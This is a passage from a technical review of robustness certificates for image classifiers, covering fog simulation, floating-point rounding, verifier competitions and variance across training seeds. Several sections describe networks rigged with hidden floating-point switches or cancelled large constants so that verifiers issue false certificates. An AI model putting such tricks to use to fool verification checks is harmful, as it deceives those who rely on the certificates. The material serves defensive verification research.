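| With training against pixel-wise attacks | 74% | 71.6% |

Across the ten networks compared, the two error rates have a correlation of about 0.87. The network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment did slightly worse on clear pictures than the ordinary one, so better accuracy on clear pictures can't explain its gain. Its error fell by 20 points on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur, so simulated blur exaggerates the benefit.

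*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others. *SynFog* (2024) suggests that realism can matter more than quantity. Fog-removal networks did better on real fog after training on its 1,350 carefully simulated image pairs than after training on 8,925 pairs from Foggy Cityscapes, which Sakaridis and colleagues made.

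### Real fog in driving pictures since 2025

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared simulated and real bad weather for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. All the networks had learned from the same clear photographs. The researchers tested them on the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C at middle severity, and on real pictures taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. They then checked whether the networks that did well on one set also did well on the other:

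| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

In tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, simulated frost, which lays pictures of ice over the scene, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. This may be partly because the simulated fog ignores distance, as DeepCert's formula does. For fog, then, the results don't support the paper's conclusion that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to collect pictures in bad weather.

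The correlations are imprecise. The paper lists only 26 combinations of network designs for these street scenes, so a measured correlation of 0.349 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.65. The overall figure of 0.759 may also overstate how well the simulations match real conditions, because Agnihotri and colleagues don't subtract the effect of a model's general quality, as Taori and colleagues did. A close match for night was always unlikely, since the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

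Adding distance to the simulation hasn't settled the matter. Mohamed and Huang used the full optical law, estimated depth maps and their measured greys to add fog to 270,000 driving photographs. They trained object detectors on these pictures or on the clear originals, then tested them on 1,140 photographs of real fog. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1:

| Training pictures | Score in real fog |
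|---|---|
| Clear | 0.0653 |
| Simulated fog, visibility 150 m | 0.0630 |
| Simulated fog, visibility 50 to 300 m | 0.0590 |

Training on simulated fog didn't help, and training on the widest range of fog gave the worst score. Training on an older set of simulated fog pictures was also no better than training on its clear originals. All of these scores are so low that fog can hardly be the main problem, since the same kind of detector scored about 0.32 in simulated fog, and about 0.26 in real fog after training on real foggy pictures. The real test pictures came from a different part of the world than the training pictures, and probably from a different kind of camera, so the test mixes the effect of fog with the effects of these other changes.

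Training on simulated fog before real fog helped slightly, but only with a learning rate ten times as high as usual. At that rate, the scores rose from the baseline of 0.2553 to between 0.2567 and 0.2670. With the usual settings, they fell to between 0.2357 and 0.2487. The published baseline used the usual rate, so some of the gain may come from the higher rate and not from the fog.

Mohamed and Huang also asked 22 people to compare their fog with the older simulation. The participants found the new fog more realistic in 93% of 440 judgements, but detectors trained with it did no better in real fog. In *FogDrive* (2026), a large set of fully simulated driving scenes, two standard image-similarity scores failed to predict how well detectors would perform on pictures after fog removal. A fog formula can therefore look realistic or score well on similarity and still predict a network's errors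 poorly.

None of these experiments tests a haze certificate directly. Researchers could test one by photographing the same road signs in clear weather and in fog, using a fixed camera beside a visibility meter. They would compute a certificate for each clear picture, then use the foggy pictures to check whether the classifier still gives the same label at the visibility the certificate implies.

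## Whether the proof holds for the software that runs

A certificate that passed such a roadside test would still describe an ideal network that computes with exact numbers. The running system rounds numbers when the camera stores the picture and again in nearly every later calculation. The verifier is also a program and can have bugs.

### Half a grey level

On a scale from 0 to 255, white haze at level 0.25 turns a pixel of 100 into 138.75 and a pixel of 102 into 140.25. The camera rounds these to 139 and 140, but no single haze level produces exactly those two values before rounding. Rounding moves a value by up to half a grey level, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a picture with many shades, almost none of the stored versions between the clear picture and blank white lie exactly on the line that Marabou checked.

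Network 1A mislabelled two of the road signs that Paterson and colleagues list, pictures 4 and 114, after a pixel-wise change of just 0.002. Rounding errors can be that large, but, like sensor noise, they don't follow the worst pattern that a pixel-wise bound allows. If every value mattered equally and the errors were independent, the worst pattern would move a score √(3 × 3,072) = 96 times as far as rounding typically does. Pixels in a flat area share the same error, so the real ratio is lower. Even so, rounding should change the label mainly just below the haze limit, where the correct label's lead is already close to zero.

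The figure of 0.002 is therefore no evidence that rounding causes errors. But the proof says nothing about the rounded pictures, and those are the only ones the classifier ever receives. The obvious repair is to widen the corruption set:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC + n, with n between −1/510 and 1/510 for each value.

This margin is half the smallest pixel-wise bound in the competition's image benchmarks, so a verifier could probably handle it on a small network, although the query now has 3,073 free inputs instead of one. The loss of certificates is a bigger problem. DeepCert's search moved in steps of 1/512, so Marabou found a wrong label within 1/512 of the clear pictures 4 and 114. Since 1/512 is slightly less than 1/510, the widened set contains an error even without haze, and network 1A loses both haze certificates completely.

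An 8-bit file also cannot store the picture that causes that error, because every other stored picture differs from the clear one by at least one grey level in at least one pixel. For white haze, enumerating the stored pictures makes more sense.

### Three million added and taken away

Networks often calculate in single precision, a number format that keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. A small number loses digits when the computer adds it to a large one.

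Rounding can make the two-pixel classifier from the first section fail at haze levels where it was proved correct. Its label is right when ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.3 is positive, which holds for all white haze below level 0.5. Suppose someone adds 3,000,000 inside the ReLU and subtracts it again afterwards. In exact arithmetic, this doesn't change the score for these pictures. But single-precision numbers of that size are 0.25 apart. At haze level 0.4, x₁ − x₂ is 0.36, so the computer stores 3,000,000.25 instead of 3,000,000.36, and the score is −0.05 instead of 0.06. The classifier now fails above level 0.375, although the proof in exact arithmetic still covers levels up to 0.5.

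Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used this trick against a certifier that should have been among the most trustworthy of its kind, because it computes in exact fractions and its developers had proved its code correct. It certifies a picture if the correct label's lead is larger than the network's Lipschitz constant times the allowed distance.

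Murray first tried three ordinary networks and found false certificates for all of them, but only at distances between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. At normal distances, a search among 8-bit pictures found none. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of those, Murray found another 8-bit picture within the certified distance that got a different label. The same attack on a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. These figures are minimums because the search can miss cases.

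So rounding is a minor risk for a network that a company trained itself and a real one for a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. To address this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the outputs anywhere in the allowed region, and requires a lead large enough to cover that movement as well. The check takes milliseconds per picture and rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It rejected few certificates in total, except on CIFAR-10. So far it works only for fully connected networks, and the program is unverified Python, although Murray checked the theory behind it with a proof assistant.

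A haze proof could include a similar allowance for rounding error. Given a proven limit on the rounding error in the gap between the correct label's score and a wrong label's, Marabou could search for haze levels at which the gap is no larger than that limit. If it found none, the proof would also hold for the rounded calculation.

### The same weights on another machine

A limit on rounding error has to hold for the machine that runs the network, and machines can add the same numbers in different orders. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, but it gives 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors add long sums in whatever order is fastest, and that order can change with the software library or the number of pictures in a batch.

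In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built sums like this into a digit classifier as hidden switches. One version labels 98.11% of test pictures correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, run on a graphics processor with PyTorch, scores 98.11% when it receives pictures in batches of ten and 0.11% when it receives them singly. A tester who uses batches to save time would miss this failure, but it would appear in a car, where the camera delivers frames one at a time.

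Szász and colleagues then gave the rigged networks to ten verifier set-ups, including several versions of β-CROWN, one of the methods inside α,β-CROWN. All ten missed both the switch that depends on precision and the best-hidden switch that depends on order. The second miss is less serious, since none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered that switch.

Earlier, in 2021, Jia and Rinard found counterexamples to robustness claims by exploiting rounding, and Zombori and colleagues designed a network that causes numerical errors in the verifier's optimiser.

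Szász and colleagues offer two partial solutions. They show that bound propagation can be made safe if it follows the exact order and precision of the deployed calculation, but that requires a machine that always adds in the same order. They also point to fixed-point arithmetic, which uses scaled whole numbers and has a known limit on its rounding error. Converting a trained network to that format changes its weights, so the proof must be done after the conversion.

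Another approach is to verify the network as a computer program, including its floating-point rounding. This kind of verification is still very limited. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. In its basic configuration, the verifier ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also 121 false alarms. PeSCo made the worst kind of mistake, declaring between 10 and 27 faulty programs safe, depending on the configuration.

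### Catching wrong answers in a competition

Ordinary programming mistakes in verifiers are harder to study, because a wrong proof looks just like a right one. The best public evidence comes from VNN-COMP, where many tools answer the same questions. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 of them. These are the results for some of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Solved | Wrong, or without a valid counterexample |
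|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The winner solved 94% of the questions overall, but results varied widely between sets of networks. On a set of road-sign networks with pixel-wise bounds, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions, and no tool produced a proof for any of them.

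A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. NeuralSAT answered 963 questions about sentence classifiers correctly and 86 incorrectly, and scored zero for that set. When tools give different answers, the one that reports an error must supply a counterexample, which the organisers check with a fixed version of standard software. Since this year, the counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed range. If the network's output misses the error condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that reported a proof, because rounding makes such cases impossible to settle fairly.

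The penalty counts mix false proofs with faulty counterexamples. Agate's 955 penalties come partly from a last-minute bug in the code that writes its counterexamples, which doesn't make its proofs less reliable. The tool ACT got penalties on seven of the eight sheared digits for which an error exists, but the published totals don't show whether it had reported those digits as safe. The winner's single penalty came on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

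A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds the error. ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about two vision transformers and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the people who proposed these questions had removed most of the pictures with known errors and warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe covers haze, blur or contrast. Apart from the sheared digits, the closest are photographs of rooms from a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, and some networks from an older benchmark on uneven brightness. The competition is therefore good evidence about the verifiers in general, but it doesn't test any corruption layer, where a mistake in a haze certificate could easily go unnoticed.

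### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. A proof-producing verifier makes the claim that no error exists checkable too, by recording why each case is impossible.

The record of the two-pixel classifier's proof by cases could be very short, because it needs only the two cases and the multiplier 0.6 for each. With the ReLU on, an error requires 0.6ε to be at least 0.3, but multiplying the limit ε ≤ 0.4 by 0.6 shows that 0.6ε is at most 0.24. With the ReLU off, an error requires 0.6ε to be at least 0.6, which the same bound rules out. A checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that in each case the inequality required for an error contradicts the bound.

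Finding the right cases and multipliers for a real network can take hours, but checking them is much simpler. A small program that works in exact fractions can do it, so trust in the result no longer depends on the quality of the verifier's code. That is useful now that AI writes some of this code. Vibecheck's developers built it with Claude Code over two months, and it came second in a competition without any penalties. A record of its reasoning that such a program could check would be a better reason to trust it than one good result.

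The records can become enormous because they grow with the number of cases. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the competition. Marabou can already produce proofs for ReLU networks, so a checked haze certificate for one of DeepCert's small networks should be possible today. That certificate would still assume exact arithmetic, so it might not hold for the software that runs, and Murray's false certificates came from a certifier without any known bug.

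### Ten training runs

All of this assumes that the weights stay the same. Companies retrain their networks, and training starts from random numbers, so the same data and settings produce a different network each time. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much this matters. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits with different random seeds, stopped each at about 99.4% accuracy, and ran α,β-CROWN on each with the same 100 test pictures. They repeated this with networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars.

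| Pictures | Pixel-wise bound | Average share certified | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracy of the digit networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, so checking accuracy won't reveal that a retrained network has lost most of its certified robustness. Some of the variation in certified robustness may come from the verifier, because Le and Cao counted only successful proofs and allowed five minutes for each. For someone who needs certificates, a robust network that the verifier can't certify is nearly as bad as a fragile one.

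The spread is also larger than most improvements researchers report for new training methods. Le and Cao looked at 11 papers whose best gains ranged from 2 to 10 percentage points, and none gave a confidence interval. If each method was trained only once, some of those gains may be luck.

Le and Cao object to training ten networks and keeping the one with the most certificates, because this treats the random seed as a setting to tune and the chosen network may not be the best on other pictures. They compared each network's results on the first 50 pictures with its results on the other 50. For digits the correlation was at least 0.97, so networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. For Mars pictures it fell as low as 0.31, but with only ten networks the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

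Their objection seems too strong for a product. The certificates apply to the chosen network and remain valid however the engineer chose it. Only the percentage of pictures certified is inflated, and certifying the network on new pictures corrects that.

Le and Cao tested pixel-wise bounds, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment for haze or blur. The spread between networks could be smaller there, since a haze proof doesn't depend on the worst pattern of tiny changes. Training ten small networks like DeepCert's 1A with different seeds and checking them on the same 30 road signs would be a first test of this.
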